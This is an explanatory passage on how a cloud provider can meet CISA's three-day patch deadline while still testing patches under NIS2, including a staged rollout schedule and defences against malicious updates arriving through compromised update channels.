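A cloud provider that serves both American agencies and European companies may have to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, in line with CISA's directive, and test each patch first under the NIS2 rules. It can do both if it prepares in advance. For example, staff could spend two hours deciding whether a new patch is urgent and four hours running automatic tests on copies of the live systems. They could then run the patch on 5% of the live machines for 12 hours and install it on the rest within 24 hours of its arrival, leaving two days to deal with problems.

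This schedule needs existing test copies, a reliable rollback and a manager on duty who can approve the change at night. An organisation that has to build a test system first will either skip the test or miss the deadline. Some equipment, such as a hospital scanner whose manufacturer has to approve each patch, won't fit the schedule. Staff have to disconnect the machine or block the attack in some other way until they can install the patch.

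Deadlines are harder to reconcile with a waiting period that guards against malicious updates. Some software teams don't install a new version until it is a week old, which would have protected them from Trivy 0.69.4 but would make them miss a three-day deadline. They can make an exception for urgent security fixes, but an attacker who controls the update channel can label malware as one. The exception should therefore depend on a source outside the vendor's control, such as the flaw's appearance in CISA's catalogue. Even then, an attacker could wait for a real emergency and publish a false patch, so staff still need to check the file's signature and test the patch on a few machines first.
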